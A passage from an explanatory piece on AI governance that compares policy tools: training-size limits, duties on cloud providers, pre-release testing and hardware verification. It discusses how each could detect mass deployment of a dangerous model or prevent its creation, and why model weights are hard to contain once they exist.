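| **Treaty with some hidden chips** | Strong if the training limit is high enough to verify | Possible in declared data centres after several years' work | Very weak |
| **Rewards for verified hardware** | Useful when access to chips is the reward | Partial | Very weak |

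For the first aim, one advantage of a size threshold is that it leaves most people alone. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 research papers says that limits on training would not restrict the use of existing models. A government could combine such a threshold with duties on cloud providers, which would help it notice when a customer rented many small groups of chips instead of one large one.

Duties on cloud companies matter more for mass deployment. They would not stop a person with one server, but someone who wanted to run thousands of copies of a model would have to rent chips, buy a large cluster or coordinate many private machines, and each of these makes detection more likely. Cloud companies could also act within hours of a warning, whereas a new chip lock would take years to spread.

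Once a model's weights are public, none of the lines can reliably prevent a one-off dangerous use. Testing before release could prevent it by keeping the model private, and limits on training could prevent it by stopping anyone from making the model. Barnett prefers stopping the training because even an unreleased model is difficult to contain. Training creates many copies on different chips, the weights of the largest open models are only about a terabyte, and nobody can prove to another country that every copy is gone.

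Barnett's approach requires governments to set a limit before they know which training run would produce the dangerous model. If the limit is too low, they give up useful models that would have done no harm. If it is too high and the weights escape, Barnett says they would have to monitor even small clusters and check what each one was running. That would be close to the hard line they had hoped to avoid.
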